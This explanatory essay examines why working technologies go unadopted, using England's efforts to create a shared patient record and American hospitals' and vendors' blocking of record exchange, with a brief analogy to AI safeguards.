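# Why technically solved problems go unadopted: from shared medical records to AI safeguards

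## What does it mean for a problem to be solved but not adopted?

A technical solution is a device, program or procedure that has been shown to do its stated job under stated conditions. Many go unadopted. Organisations decline to buy them, buy them but leave them switched off, or write them into the rules while staff carry on as before. One of the longest-running examples is the attempt in medicine to let any doctor who treats a patient read that patient's whole history, wherever earlier doctors recorded it.

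On 2 July 1998 the British prime minister, Tony Blair, spoke at a London conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the tax-funded National Health Service (NHS). If someone from Birmingham had an accident in Bradford, he said, it "should be possible" for the doctors there to call up that person's records at once. Blair set no date for this in the speech, which Light (1999) printed in full in *Future Challenges for the NHS*. Two months later, the NHS's head of information technology published a new strategy with a deadline. *Information for Health* (Burns, 1998) committed the service to a lifelong electronic record for every person in the country and to emergency access at any hour, all by 2005.

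The need for shared medical records is common. Clarke, Warren and colleagues (2018), in *Guiding interoperable electronic health records through patient-sharing networks*, followed 19.6 million patients through 155 English hospital providers between 2013 and 2015. On 14.7 million occasions, 12% of the total, a patient went to a different hospital from the last one. Even today, the doctor at the new hospital sees only part of the patient's history. *The single patient record explained*, an August 2026 guide from the King's Fund, a health think tank, gives the example of someone from Devon who falls ill in London. The emergency staff can open a summary of medications, allergies, long-term conditions and significant history, but may not be able to see past appointments or test results. The family doctor in Devon does not automatically see what the London hospital did.

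Engineers in 1998 could already do most of the separate jobs involved. Storage was no great obstacle, since Burns put the share of computerised general practices (the family doctors, or GPs, whom most patients see first) at 85%. The NHS also had its own data network, NHSnet. According to Public Finance's *NHS Executive stresses IT targets unchanged by Plan* (2000), 71% of English practices were connected by the end of October 2000, ten months after the deadline for connecting every computerised practice. With the new NHS Number, two computers could match their files on the same person, and agreed message formats existed for some administrative and clinical traffic. For access control, meaning the rules and software that decide who may open which record, Burns could list authentication, audit trails and electronic signatures as tools, but there was no agreement on how to use them. He wrote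 that the professions and the public had to settle how much out-of-hours access was right before a technical solution could be chosen.

Other parts were missing altogether. More than three-quarters of acute hospitals had yet to invest in the clinical systems that an electronic record requires, and the NHS had no common record structure and no universal coded list of drugs. Anderson, Kelly and Wells were harsher in *A New IT Strategy for Healthcare*, a paper for the Labour government that took office in 1997. They wrote that GPs used competing, incompatible products, most hospital consultants had no PC on their desks, and NHSnet used a mail standard that had already lost the market to the internet's protocols.

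Blair's plan therefore meant combining existing technology with some that had yet to be built. People elsewhere were already doing this on a smaller scale. In *Reviewing the integration of patient data*, Cruz-Correia, Vieira-Marques and colleagues (2007) searched the literature from 1995 to 2005 and found 56 distinct projects, most of them regional, that joined up patient data from different systems. In 2008, Greenhalgh and colleagues wrote that nobody in the world had achieved Blair's vision on a large scale. The King's Fund now names Singapore, Estonia and Denmark as countries with unified records, though all three are far smaller than England. Whether the problem counted as "solved" in 1998 depends largely on whether one means solved for a city or for a country.

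### Records, and ways of joining them

An electronic health record is the record that a hospital, practice or other provider keeps about a patient on its own computers. Burns, however, called one institution's file an "electronic patient record" and used "electronic health record" for the history from cradle to grave, so the term may have that meaning in British documents of that period. The cradle-to-grave version is now called a single patient record, which gives every authorised provider one view of a patient's whole history. The English programme that went before Parliament in 2026 has the same name.

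Interoperability is the ability of different record systems to exchange data and interpret what they receive. Doctors need both, because a system that receives a hospital's file may fail to match it to the right patient, or to detect that a drug it lists is one the patient already takes under another name. In 1998, GPs with electronic records had to convert them back to paper whenever a patient changed practice.

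Indiana has one of the older working exchanges for medical records. *Identification of Hypertension in Electronic Health Records Through Computable Phenotype Development* describes how the exchange takes in data from each hospital's own system and matches every item to a person through a master index. It then translates data such as laboratory results and blood pressure readings into a standard vocabulary before storing them. The matching and translation let a doctor use the data without ever having seen the sending hospital's software.

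There are two basic ways to give that doctor a single view. In the first, every provider sends copies of its data to a central store, and doctors read them there. In the second, the data stay where they arose, and when a doctor opens a patient's page, software queries each hospital and practice and shows the results side by side on one screen. Burns called this second method "data-pull" and warned that it needs response times of under a second. An early English programme tried it, and Healthcare in Europe's *A national electronic healthcare system* mentions 17 communities working on standards for such a "virtual" record.

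Burns preferred to begin with messages for the country as a whole. A hospital would send its X-ray report to the GP's system without waiting for a request, the system would file it, and the lifelong record would build up at the GP's practice. He also described a hybrid, with a summary sent ahead and the details fetched on demand.

The choice affects security and legal control as well as speed. A central store gives a thief one very large target. It also raises the question of who the data controller is, the body that under UK and EU law decides why and how personal data are used and is responsible for that use. A GP who has always been the controller of her patients' records may see a central store as taking them away from her, but she may be less likely to see a screen that way if it leaves the records in her practice. The King's Fund notes that the English bill leaves the choice largely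 open. Indiana uses a compromise in which each provider loads its own separate "vault" and one institute in Indianapolis holds all the vaults, according to *Progress along developmental tracks for electronic health records implementation*.

### Five stages

People who argue about whether a technology has succeeded are often talking about different stages. It helps to distinguish five: the solution works in a test, an organisation adopts it, people use it, it improves the outcome, and it lasts.

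In *A randomized, controlled trial of clinical information shared from another institution*, Overhage, Dexter and colleagues (2002) describe a pilot trial that gave emergency physicians at two city departments information from another hospital's computer records. Such a trial can show that sharing records is feasible, but not that a hospital without researchers would pay for it.

Adoption is an organisation's decision to install or require a solution. Use means that people rely on it in their daily work, and whether they do can depend on how tasks are divided among staff. In one English emergency department studied by Greenhalgh and colleagues, receptionists could not open the new shared summary because an official leaflet had promised patients that receptionists would not see their clinical details. The task went to healthcare assistants, whose routine it did not fit, and the department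 struggled to get at the records. In another department, someone already fetched test results from a computer for the doctors, and the summary was no more trouble than any other record. Small software changes can also affect use. *Directly Integrating Health Information Exchange (HIE) Data with the Electronic Health Record* reports that emergency clinicians turned to shared data more often once it appeared inside their own hospital's record system.

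There is less evidence on outcomes. Supporters of the 1992 strategy that produced NHSnet claimed it would save £100 million a year, but five years later *Rethinking NHS networking* found no firm published evidence that it had saved anything. The Regenstrief Institute (2018), the Indianapolis body that houses the vaults, acknowledged that researchers knew very little about whether patients do better when emergency staff consult shared records. A system can last for decades without clear evidence that it helps patients. Indiana's exchange began in the 1990s and now connects more than 100 hospitals and 14,000 practices.

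An invented example shows how the number of hospitals shrinks from stage to stage. It starts with 100 hospitals and a program that gives emergency doctors the records of patients from elsewhere. A hospital counts at each stage only if it has passed all the earlier ones.

| Stage | What has to be true | Hospitals left |
|---|---|---|
| Works in a test | The program did its job in a fair trial, and every hospital could have it | 100 |
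| Adopted | The hospital has installed it | 60 |
| Used | Doctors open it for most patients from elsewhere | 30 |
| Improves the outcome | Those patients do measurably better | 12 |
| Lasts | They still do five years later | 8 |

The pass rates for the four steps are 60%, 50%, 40% and two-thirds. None looks disastrous alone, but multiplied together they leave 8%. A minister who announces 60% adoption and a critic who reports 8% success can therefore both be right.

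The multiplication also shows how little improving one stage alone can achieve. Suppose a new law makes all 100 hospitals install the program. If the later rates hold, about 13 end up with a lasting benefit (100 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 2/3). Getting doctors to open the program in all 60 hospitals that already have it would do slightly better, at 16. Even 13 is probably too high, since the hospitals that installed the program without being required to were presumably the keen ones. Greenhalgh and colleagues made this point about their own sites, which officials had picked from 56 applicants partly for their record with new technology. They said that weaknesses that did not show at those sites were likely to appear as the programme spread.

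The same reasoning applies to AI safeguards, which are technical measures to prevent, detect or limit harm from AI systems. A filter that catches dangerous requests in a laboratory protects nobody until a company installs it and keeps it running, and its inventors may have no say in whether that happens.

### Four explanations

Why do the numbers fall? Four explanations come up again and again, in medicine and outside it.

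1. Someone loses control: the solution takes tasks, data or decisions away from people who are in a position to block it.
2. Those who pay are not those who gain, so the party that has to do the work has little reason to start.
3. The institution pursues another purpose than the one it states, and the solution serves only the stated one.
4. The problem was not solved, because the product fails at the job that people actually need done.

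One technology can attract all four objections. A small minority of the GPs whom Greenhalgh and colleagues studied felt that their role was to protect patients' data, and that sharing it meant handing it to the government. Practices had to upload the records, while emergency departments benefited most directly. Many users found the software "clunky" and gave up on it until it improved. The sharpest objection about purpose came earlier. Anderson and colleagues argued that the central body buying NHS computers wanted them for administration and for running the internal market, in which hospitals competed for contracts, and that clinicians therefore got systems that did little for patients. This was a polemic, but the health secretary, Frank Dobson, said much the same in his foreword to Burns. He wrote that there had been too much emphasis on financial data, at the expense of systems that could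 directly benefit patients.

The explanations differ on what should get a stalled solution adopted. If the problem is control, giving the objectors a say over the data should help even if the software stays the same. If it is cost, paying whoever does the work should be enough. If the product was never good enough, it should spread once somebody fixes it, without payments or persuasion. But if the institution has another purpose, it may accept the money and the improved product, install everything, and go on as before.

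Greenhalgh and colleagues would be wary of this exercise. They counted eight interacting influences at their four sites and thought that searching for the separate, repeatable effect of each would probably be fruitless. They may well be right about a single hospital or practice, but their warning has less force where a government changed one thing, such as a payment or a penalty, across hundreds of hospitals at once.

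## What happened when England tried to give every patient one record?

Blair's government abandoned its own strategy in 2002, three years before the deadline. After a seminar in Downing Street that year, it launched the National Programme for IT, the largest public-sector computer project the UK had attempted. Burns had wanted local NHS bodies to own their systems, with national standards so that the systems could exchange data. Under the new programme, the Department of Health would buy systems for whole regions. *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (Campion-Awwad, Hayton and colleagues, 2014) attributes this approach to a wish to cut costs and get systems into hospitals quickly.

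Earlier projects had given mixed results. Between 1994 and 1997, staff at two hospitals, in Burton and Wirral, responded well to electronic records, though nobody published the full evaluation. Another scheme, begun in 1988, put hospital-wide systems into seven trusts (the NHS organisations that run hospitals and other services). By 1995 it had saved £3.3 million, against an expected £10.4 million. When the national programme began, one estimate put the failure rate for all healthcare IT projects at 60–80%.

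### The National Programme for IT

The programme was meant to give each patient two records. A Detailed Care Record would hold the full history, shared by the patient's GP and nearby hospitals and community services. A Summary Care Record would hold key facts such as allergies, and staff treating the patient anywhere in England could open it. So even if the programme had gone to plan, the Bradford doctors in Blair's speech would have seen only a summary of their Birmingham patient's record.

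In 2003–04 the department signed five ten-year contracts, worth about £5 billion in total, with four companies. BT took London, Fujitsu the South, Accenture the East and North East, and Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC) the North West and West Midlands. The companies had until the end of 2007 to supply systems to every trust and, outside the South, every GP practice. They had until 2010 to finish joining those systems up.

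Two of the four suppliers soon left. Accenture set aside $450 million for expected losses, and CSC took over its regions. The department ended Fujitsu's contract in 2008 after a dispute over whether Fujitsu should be paid more for what it called "new requirements". The department insisted that most of these were repairs needed to make the system fit for purpose.

The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, reported in *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011) that the department expected to spend £11.4 billion on the programme by 2015–16. People often mistake this figure for the money actually spent. By 31 March 2011, the department and local NHS organisations had spent £6.4 billion. About £2 billion of that went on building national systems, £2.7 billion on care records systems for hospitals and practices, and £1.7 billion on running costs and management.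 Care records, the part in the worst trouble, accounted for £4.3 billion of the £5 billion still to be spent.

The national systems included a broadband network for the NHS and a system for sending X-rays between hospitals electronically, and the auditors thought that most of them were giving the NHS valuable services. The care records systems fared much worse. They required hospitals to replace the software their doctors and nurses used to write notes, which the network and the X-ray system did not.

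| Type of organisation | Systems in the original contracts | Systems in the contracts of March 2011 | Delivered by March 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute (general hospital) trusts | 171 | 122 | 19 |
| Community health services | 152 | 131 | 95 |
| Mental health trusts | 58 | 56 | 21 |
| GP practices | 5,643 | 4,400 | 1,377 |
| Ambulance trusts | 11 | 6 | 6 |

The 19 systems for acute trusts were 11% of what the department had first ordered, and two of them were older than the programme. The National Audit Office concluded that the programme would not achieve its aim of an electronic record for every patient.

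The department saved little by ordering less. In London it halved the number of acute hospital systems and dropped all 1,243 GP practices and the ambulance service. This saved only £73 million on its £1,021 million contract with BT, because the standard product had not worked and BT charged more to tailor it to each trust.

The department preferred a different measure of progress. It told the auditors that 91% of the functions of the acute hospital system for London and the South had been "proven to work". By then, 15 of the 74 acute trusts originally due to get a system there had one. Both figures may be accurate, because the 91% counts software modules that had worked somewhere, not hospitals that had a system. The auditors warned that it risked giving an overly positive picture. They also found that figures the suppliers gave them on 13 May 2011 did not match those the department had given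 the day before, and the department could not explain the difference in time for publication.

The failure in hospitals was mostly not a case of doctors refusing a good system. The House of Commons Committee of Public Accounts reported in 2007 that suppliers had not finished essential clinical software, and that serious faults in the systems were adding to resistance among staff. A hospital cannot turn down a product that nobody has completed, and staff who have seen a bad version have reason to be wary of the next. Campion-Awwad and colleagues blame haste, an over-centralised design and weak project management, as well as politicians who consulted too little and left worries about confidentiality unsettled. The auditors did not survey staff or measure benefits, so we cannot tell from their figures how doctors would have treated a system that worked.

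In 2009 the department stopped trying to replace every system and let trusts keep the ones they had, adding the parts they needed if these met common standards. It estimated that making the resulting mix of systems work together would cost at least £220 million. A new coalition government dismantled the programme in 2011, but the costs of leaving its contracts continued into 2013–14.

### The Summary Care Record

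The summary remained in use after the programme ended. In the King's Fund's example, London emergency staff can open it when a patient arrives from Devon. It was expected to cost £150 million, which made it cheaper than the hospital systems, and it was simpler because each GP practice just uploaded an extract of its records to a national store. The NHS wrote to patients beforehand and created a summary for everyone who did not object.

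Greenhalgh and colleagues evaluated the shared record at its first four sites, in the same 2008 study that the receptionists' story comes from. They interviewed 250 staff and spent about 1,500 hours watching people work. The NHS had written to 614,052 patients at these sites, and fewer than 1% opted out. GP practices were much less willing to take part, and between 7% and 42% of them stayed out, depending on the site.

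Patients, unlike their doctors, did not appear to mind the record, but the patients' silence is weak evidence of consent. In a companion study, *Patients' attitudes to the summary care record and HealthSpace* (2008), Greenhalgh and colleagues found that most of the patients they interviewed did not know about the record and could not remember being told of it. Some of the 99% had considered the matter and agreed, while others had presumably thrown the letter away.

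Two years later, the same group asked what happened once records existed. *Adoption and non-adoption of a shared electronic summary record in England*, published in the BMJ in 2010, covers 416,325 patient visits to three out-of-hours and walk-in services. Clinicians opened a summary in 4% of all visits, and in 21% of those where the patient had one. These figures imply that the patient had a summary in only about 19% of visits. Clinicians who looked would usually have found nothing, which gave them little reason to make a habit of checking.

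Clinicians did not need to open the record every time, since a doctor can bandage a sprained ankle without knowing the patient's history. But that does not easily explain why some clinicians never opened an available record while others did so up to 84% of the time. Which clinician saw the patient mattered more than any other factor the researchers examined. Loss of control does not explain this variation well either, because the clinicians at these services had no records of their own to give up and were only being offered someone else's. Greenhalgh and colleagues found some signs of better care when clinicians looked at the record, but no direct evidence of improved safety.

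### Research, planning and two halted collections

The records described so far were for direct care, meaning the treatment of the patient they describe. The same data also have what the NHS calls secondary uses. A health authority can use the data to plan clinics, a university to test whether a drug causes strokes, and a company to develop a product. A patient who is glad for an emergency doctor to see her history may feel differently about an analyst she will never meet, and the government misjudged that difference twice in a decade.

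The first attempt was care.data. In 2013, NHS England, which ran the health service day to day, planned to link coded information from every GP practice to hospital records. A 2012 law allowed the NHS's central data body to require practices to hand over this information. In January 2014 the NHS sent households across England a leaflet about the scheme. It had no opt-out form, so patients who objected had to contact their practice. In a BBC poll, fewer than a third of adults remembered receiving it. Newspapers then reported that a society of actuaries had obtained years of hospital records and used them in work on insurance pricing. NHS England postponed the collection that February and never managed to start it nationally. Ministers closed the scheme in July 2016, when Fiona Caldicott, the government's adviser on patient data, recommended a simpler way to opt out.

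In May 2021 NHS Digital, the successor to that data body, announced another collection from GP records, again for planning and research. Collection was due to begin on 1 July, and patients who wanted to keep their data out had until 23 June to send their practice a form. The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' professional body and trade union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners both asked for a delay. According to the Guardian, all 36 practices in the London borough of Tower Hamlets had agreed to withhold their patients' data. More than a million people opted out of secondary uses of their data in June alone. Ministers first moved the start to September and then dropped the date. They promised not to begin until patients could have their data deleted after an upload, researchers could work on the data in a secure environment without taking copies, and the public had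 been properly informed.

The million people who opted out were only about 2% of those registered with an English GP, so this was not a widespread public revolt. Still, that is a higher share than opted out of the Summary Care Record, and they did it in a month without being sent a letter.

Extracting coded data from GP systems was fairly routine by 2021, and the software did not stop either collection. The officials in charge had not persuaded enough patients and doctors that they would use the data only as promised, and short deadlines made it look as if they would rather avoid having to persuade them.

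### The Health Bill of 2026

The government returned to direct care with the single patient record. In May 2026, ministers introduced the legislation for it in the Commons as the Health Bill, which they also call the NHS Modernisation Bill. Their fact sheet, *Health Bill* (2026), cites a public deliberation with 2,000 people, most of whom favoured the record and wanted strong security. Understanding Patient Data's *The Single Patient Record* (2026), a briefing for MPs, adds that nine in ten Britons want better access to their medical records and that many believe a single record already exists. People who want to see their own records may not want thousands of NHS staff to be able to see them.

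The bill would let the health secretary make regulations on who must share data, who may see it and how to punish those who do not comply, but it would not itself build anything. According to the press release *Better patient care as NHS set to introduce Single Patient Record*, all NHS providers, including hospitals and GPs, will have to share data. The law firm Hill Dickinson's guide, *The Single Patient Record*, notes that the regulations could impose fines and set aside the usual duty of confidentiality for data used within the record. Before making the regulations, ministers would have to consult on them and get approval from both Houses of Parliament.

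Some of the planning looks like a response to the programme of 2002. The government intends to connect existing systems wherever it can, and to use several suppliers with none dominant. It will begin with maternity care and with frail older people. The timetable in the *Health Bill* fact sheet has three dates:

- By March 2027, clinicians should have better access to the records of at least 80% of patients, through links between the regional shared records that already exist.
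- From 2028, all patients should be able to see a core set of their data in the NHS App.
- By 2030, the record should cover the full range of data for the whole population.

If the last date holds, it will come 25 years after the deadline that Burns set.

**Who would control the record.** Each GP practice, in effect the partners who own it, is currently the data controller for its own patients (Ali, 2026, *Data sovereignty and stewardship*). NHS England wants a different arrangement for the new record. Pulse's *GPs will not have data controller role within NHS single patient record* reports the minutes of a committee meeting in May 2025, which the campaign group medConfidential obtained through a freedom of information request. The committee agreed that it would "not be appropriate" for GPs to control a record drawn from many services, and that the NHS should control it instead. It also thought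 that patients would expect to own their records, but did not settle how they could.

The same bill abolishes NHS England and moves its functions to the health department and the wider system. The controller may therefore be a government department run by a minister. Ali, a trainee GP, is uneasy about this and describes it as a shift in control from clinicians to politicians.

The BMA opposes the transfer. Its IT lead for GPs in England, Mark Coley, told Pulse that GPs must remain controllers of the GP record so that they can keep it confidential and speak for their patients when others ask for data. The BMA published a press release, *GPs have ‘real concerns’ over Single Patient Record* (2026), on the day of the bill's second reading, its first full Commons debate. In it, David Wrigley, a deputy chair of the BMA's GP committee, feared that the law would allow uses of the data that patients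 would not reasonably expect. He also asked whether the government would build on the tools that already let other NHS staff view GP records, or make a complete copy and control that copy itself.

The dispute is hard to settle because the bill leaves that choice open. GPs could probably remain controllers of data that stay in their practices, but they are unlikely to be controllers of a central copy.

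Wes Streeting, until recently the health secretary, took a different view of the doctors. In the debate on 1 June, he urged ministers to "face down powerful producer interests", a term for groups that supply a public service and, in the speaker's view, run it for their own benefit. *Streeting calls on Government to ‘face down’ powerful interests over NHS data* reports that he accused these groups of thinking that patient data belonged to them. He wanted patients to decide who could see their records. James Murray, the new health secretary, promised strict safeguards and an audit trail showing who had opened which records. The bill passed its second reading without any party forcing a vote.

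The Health Bill reached the House of Lords on 9 September. Collis (2026), in *Health Bill threatens to derail Burnham's drive for public control*, predicted close scrutiny there because it was the first major NHS legislation since 2022. The list of papers in UK Parliament's *Health Bill* (2026) suggests he was right. By 24 November, peers were on their seventh list of amendments for the committee stage, where they go through a bill line by line. The bill was still unfinished on 1 December, when PoliticsHome's opinion article *The single patient record must have trust built into it from the start* (2026) called for open standards and patients' rights to be written into it. After committee, the bill has two more stages in the Lords, and the Commons must then agree to any changes before it can become law.

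### Turf or confidentiality?

Streeting's charge implies that GPs are defending their turf, meaning the tasks, data and decisions that a group controls and expects to keep. On this reading, GPs talk about confidentiality because it sounds better than power. The BMA says that GPs hold the records in trust, and that patients will tell them less if somebody else decides who can read the records. Either motive would lead the BMA to oppose the transfer, so we cannot tell from its opposition alone which motive it has.

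The 2008 figures favour Streeting. If confidentiality had been the main concern, we would expect patients to have objected at least as often as their doctors, but they hardly objected at all. This evidence is much weaker because many patients had not noticed the letter, but it still doesn't support the doctors.

There is also a little testimony. Brennan, a historian of NHS computing, suggested in an interview with Campion-Awwad and colleagues that some doctors and the BMA had used confidentiality as cover for self-interest in the 1990s. Campion-Awwad and colleagues had no doubt that the concern was genuine on the whole. The BMA had engaged Ross Anderson, the Cambridge computer scientist who later wrote the paper for the incoming Labour government, to study the security of clinical systems. His work appeared in 1996, six years before the national programme. There was also reason for concern,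 because the 1992 NHS strategy had included patients' HIV status in its minimum data set, although the law on venereal disease restricted that knowledge to the patient and the provider.

GPs do sometimes talk openly about protecting their own interests. Below the article in Pulse, where only GPs may comment, one predicted that the change would help other providers take over the work of general practice. Another wanted "fair compensation" for data they thought would be worth billions, and a third suspected a pretext for cutting funds. One feared that patients would stop confiding in their doctors. There were only thirteen comments, and people who comment on trade news tend to be the angry ones. Perhaps more telling, the chair of the BMA's GP committee had told a webinar that the committee was considering collective action over patient data, which would put "a spanner in the works" for the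 government. The committee was already in a dispute with ministers over changes to online access, and control of the records gave it something to bargain with.

But being a data controller is not very attractive, because it brings legal duties, paperwork and the risk of being sued over a breach. Azeem Majeed, a GP and professor at Imperial College London, told Pulse that many GPs might welcome the transfer for that reason, and that a practice could not realistically oversee data from hospitals and mental health services anyway. He still worried about losing the GP as gatekeeper. One GP in the comments complained of having to write risk assessments for data sharing that practices were not allowed to refuse. If GPs cared only about their own comfort, they might well hand all this to the government. The turf explanation can hold only if they value the power to refuse more than they dislike the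 work that comes with it.

The best evidence for the confidentiality reading comes from care.data and the 2021 collection. Patients themselves objected to both, and the government later conceded that they should have had better information and an easier way to opt out. The GPs who resisted in 2021 agreed with a million of their patients. They also reasonably asked what would happen to data collected for treatment, since such data are attractive for other purposes.

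The government replies that the new record is for direct care and that the bill creates no new legal route to secondary uses. Researchers and planners will still be able to obtain data from it wherever existing law allows. Sam Smith of medConfidential told Pulse that politicians would use the record however they wanted. He cited a recent ministerial instruction to give the research project UK Biobank GP data that had been collected on a promise of use for the pandemic only. Pulse describes the transfer as opt-in and UK Biobank's participants are volunteers, which weakens the example. But a minister did change the terms after the data was collected, and Smith says the new record would make that easy. In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), medConfidential accuses researchers more broadly of working around patients' choices.

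Some of the safeguards that Murray promised are also not ready. In a Lords speech quoted in Liberal England's blog post *Mental health patients are declining treatment* (2026), the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones said that the service for auditing access to records was still in a private trial, and that NHS England had no date for showing patients the logs in the app. He also pointed to complaints about the London Care Record, a regional shared record, where two NHS bodies could not confirm that every access had been legitimate.

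I think concern for confidentiality better explains the doctors' objections to secondary uses of records, where patients have twice backed the doctors and ministers have twice retreated. The turf explanation is more plausible for direct care.

Patient records can be kept confidential without GPs holding the controller's role. An independent body could hold it, or patients could decide who sees what, as Streeting wants and as some researchers proposed in 2001. The BMA has asked for the one arrangement that keeps the decision with its members. Ministers could find out how much that matters to the BMA by offering other safeguards instead, such as access logs that patients can read, an independent body to approve any secondary use, and a ban on changing the terms after the data have been collected. If the BMA accepted these and gave up the controller's role, Streeting would have been wrong about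 its motives.

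## Why do hospitals and software companies withhold records they could share?

In England, GPs and ministers argue about who should control a patient's record. American hospitals compete for patients and buy their software from competing companies, so a record there is also worth money to whoever holds it.

A hospital might withhold a patient's record because sharing it makes it easier for her to go elsewhere for the rest of her treatment. As a hypothetical example, suppose that sending the record electronically saves the hospital $50 in staff time, but there is a 1% chance that she leaves as a result. If her future treatment is worth $10,000 to the hospital, sharing costs it $100 on average, for an expected net loss of $50 per record.

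The two hospitals together still gain, because the second receives the $10,000 that the first loses. If both shared and lost equally many patients to each other, each would keep its $50, but neither can rely on the other to share. The result also depends heavily on the 1% figure. Below 0.5%, the first hospital would gain by sharing, but few hospitals are likely to know their own figure that precisely.

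If the same company owns both hospitals, it keeps the $10,000 whichever one the patient chooses, so it gains the full $50 by sharing. We would therefore expect hospital systems (groups of hospitals under one owner) to share records freely within the group and reluctantly outside it.

*Health information exchange, system size and information silos* (Miller and Tucker, 2014) found roughly this pattern. Miller and Tucker used a 2007 American Hospital Association survey of 4,060 hospitals and filled gaps from the next two years' surveys. Among hospitals that belonged to a system, 68% exchanged data electronically with others in it, but only 17% of all hospitals exchanged data with anyone outside. Miller and Tucker ran a probit regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. They controlled for the hospitals' size, type, patients' insurance and state,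 and for the age and make of their software.

Each additional hospital that a system had in the same area raised the chance of sharing records inside the system by about 2 percentage points and lowered the chance of sharing them outside by about 0.7 points. Because the chance of outside sharing starts at only 17%, three more hospitals would reduce it by about 2 points, or an eighth.

A large hospital system might share less with outsiders because it can treat most of its patients' problems itself. Miller and Tucker accept this possibility, but they also looked for signs that fear of losing patients played a part. The link between system size and reluctance to share was stronger where patients' insurance made it easier for them to leave. It was also stronger among specialist hospitals and those that paid their staff more, which may have had more to lose. Miller and Tucker call this evidence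 inconclusive. Their data also covered only a single point in time, so it cannot show whether a hospital shares less as its system grows.

Hospitals' fear of losing patients affected the design of a records exchange in Charleston, South Carolina. The Carolina eHealth Alliance, founded in 2011, covered only emergency departments. A doctor had four hours to view a patient's assembled record and could not save it into the hospital's own system. The alliance's founder, Frank Clark, explained that the hospitals did not want anyone "trying to lure the patient to another facility".

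Hospitals and practices may be more willing to receive records than to send them. *Asymmetric Interoperability as a Strategy Among Provider Group Health Information Exchange* suggests that some providers want to make it easy for new patients to join and hard for existing ones to leave. Health systems lose millions of dollars a year in revenue when patients go elsewhere, which the industry calls "leakage".

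### The software companies

The companies that sell record systems also risk losing customers, in their case hospitals. A hospital that changes its software has to take years of records with it. Suppose getting them out in a usable form costs $5 million. The current vendor can then charge up to $5 million more than an equally good rival before the hospital gains anything by leaving. A vendor that builds an easy export tool gives up that advantage.

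CenterWatch's *Information blocking routine among vendors and health systems* explains that a vendor may also attract more providers by making it difficult to link its product to other vendors' systems. If most hospitals in a city use one system and share records easily with each other, the next hospital to buy has a strong reason to pick the same one. Economists call this a network effect, meaning that a product becomes more valuable to each user as others join.

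Epic, the largest American vendor, has a record-sharing tool called Care Everywhere. *Vendor of choice and the effectiveness of policies* found that the tool had increased sharing among hospitals that used Epic, but that isolated networks left many other hospitals out. Smaller and rural hospitals suffered most in Epic's case, since only 21% of the hospitals using its software were rural. So a vendor can strengthen its hold on the market without refusing anyone a record, even while improving care for many patients.

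### The HITECH subsidies

In 2009 Congress passed the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health Act, or HITECH, which paid hospitals to adopt electronic records. By 2017 acute care hospitals had received about $21 billion.

The HITECH payments had a large effect on hospitals' adoption of electronic records. Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared 4,268 hospitals that could claim the payments with 851 that could not, using data from 2008 to 2015. According to the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017), adoption among eligible hospitals rose by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments and 14.2 points a year afterwards. Among the other hospitals, the annual increase went from 0.1 to 3.3 points. If the eligible hospitals would otherwise have sped up as much as the others, HITECH added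 about 8 points a year, more than half of their new rate.

That assumption is open to doubt. The act paid acute hospitals, so the comparison group was other kinds of hospitals, which had hardly begun to adopt electronic records when the payments started. But the difference is large enough that the subsidies probably explain a good part of it.

To qualify, a hospital had to put its system to "meaningful use", which the government defined through a list of requirements. One of the first was to test at least once whether the software could exchange key clinical information. Miller and Tucker point out that a test with fictional patient data would have counted. Later stages of the programme required hospitals to send some summaries of care electronically. Certified products also had to use a common language, but the rules left gaps, and *Vendor of choice and the effectiveness of policies* found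 that vendors could build their exchange functions in different ways.

The subsidy made it more worthwhile for hospitals to buy a records system, but did much less to make sharing each record worthwhile. In the invented example, a hospital that had passed its test and collected the subsidy would still expect to lose $50 every time it sent a record to a competitor.

### What the exchanges reported

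Five years into the subsidies, there was still little evidence on how often anyone withheld records deliberately. Adler-Milstein and Pfeifer (2017), in *Information Blocking*, asked people who ran health information exchanges like Indiana's about it. Their survey ran from October 2015 to January 2016 and got 60 replies, a 57% response rate.

In a survey of health information exchanges, half of the respondents said that vendors routinely engaged in information blocking, meaning business practices that interfere with the exchange of records. A quarter said the same of hospitals and health systems. Healthcare Innovation's *Information Blocking is Routine and Fairly Widespread, Survey of HIEs Finds* (2017) reports that 49% said vendors often or routinely sold products with limited interoperability, and 47% said vendors charged high fees for exchange that bore no relation to its cost. Among hospitals,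 the most common form was pressing other providers to adopt a particular technology. Only 22% said that hospitals often controlled where patients went by sharing records selectively, which is the behaviour in the invented example. But 77% thought that hospitals blocked information at least occasionally to strengthen their market position.

These figures need some caution because half of 60 is only 30 people, and all of them ran exchanges. They were well placed to see requests fail, but also likely to blame others, and a vendor with its own network may compete with them directly. They could only guess at motives. A vendor that charges a high fee may be protecting its market, or its product may be badly designed and expensive to connect.

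Everson, Patel and Adler-Milstein (2021), in *Information blocking remains prevalent at the start of 21st Century Cures Act*, repeated the survey shortly before new federal rules took effect. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies medical software for the federal government, summarised the results in *Information Blocking Through the Eyes of Health Information Exchanges*. This time 55% of exchanges said that vendors blocked information at least sometimes, and 30% said the same of health systems. The two surveys used different answer categories, so their figures do not show a trend.

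The exchanges reported more blocking in regions where vendors competed harder. This fits the commercial explanation, since a vendor without rivals has little reason to fear that customers will leave. More competition between vendors therefore might not, by itself, lead to more sharing of records.

### The ban and its slow enforcement

Congress banned information blocking in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) explains that the act covers healthcare providers, developers of certified software, and the networks and exchanges that connect them. A developer or network breaks the rules if it knew, or should have known, that a practice was likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information. A provider must also have known that the practice was unreasonable, which is harder to prove.

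Under the act, a provider may refuse a request or delay answering it to prevent harm to a patient, protect privacy or keep a system secure, or because it cannot feasibly do what the requester wants. These and the other exceptions each have detailed conditions. Parsons Behle & Latimer's *Information Blocking Enforcement Has Arrived* advises providers to write down their reason at the time, because one recorded after a complaint is worth much less.

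Developers and networks that block information risk fines of up to $1 million per violation. Developers can also lose their certification, which is serious because hospitals need certified software to avoid cuts in payments from Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people. Providers face cuts in Medicare payments rather than fines.

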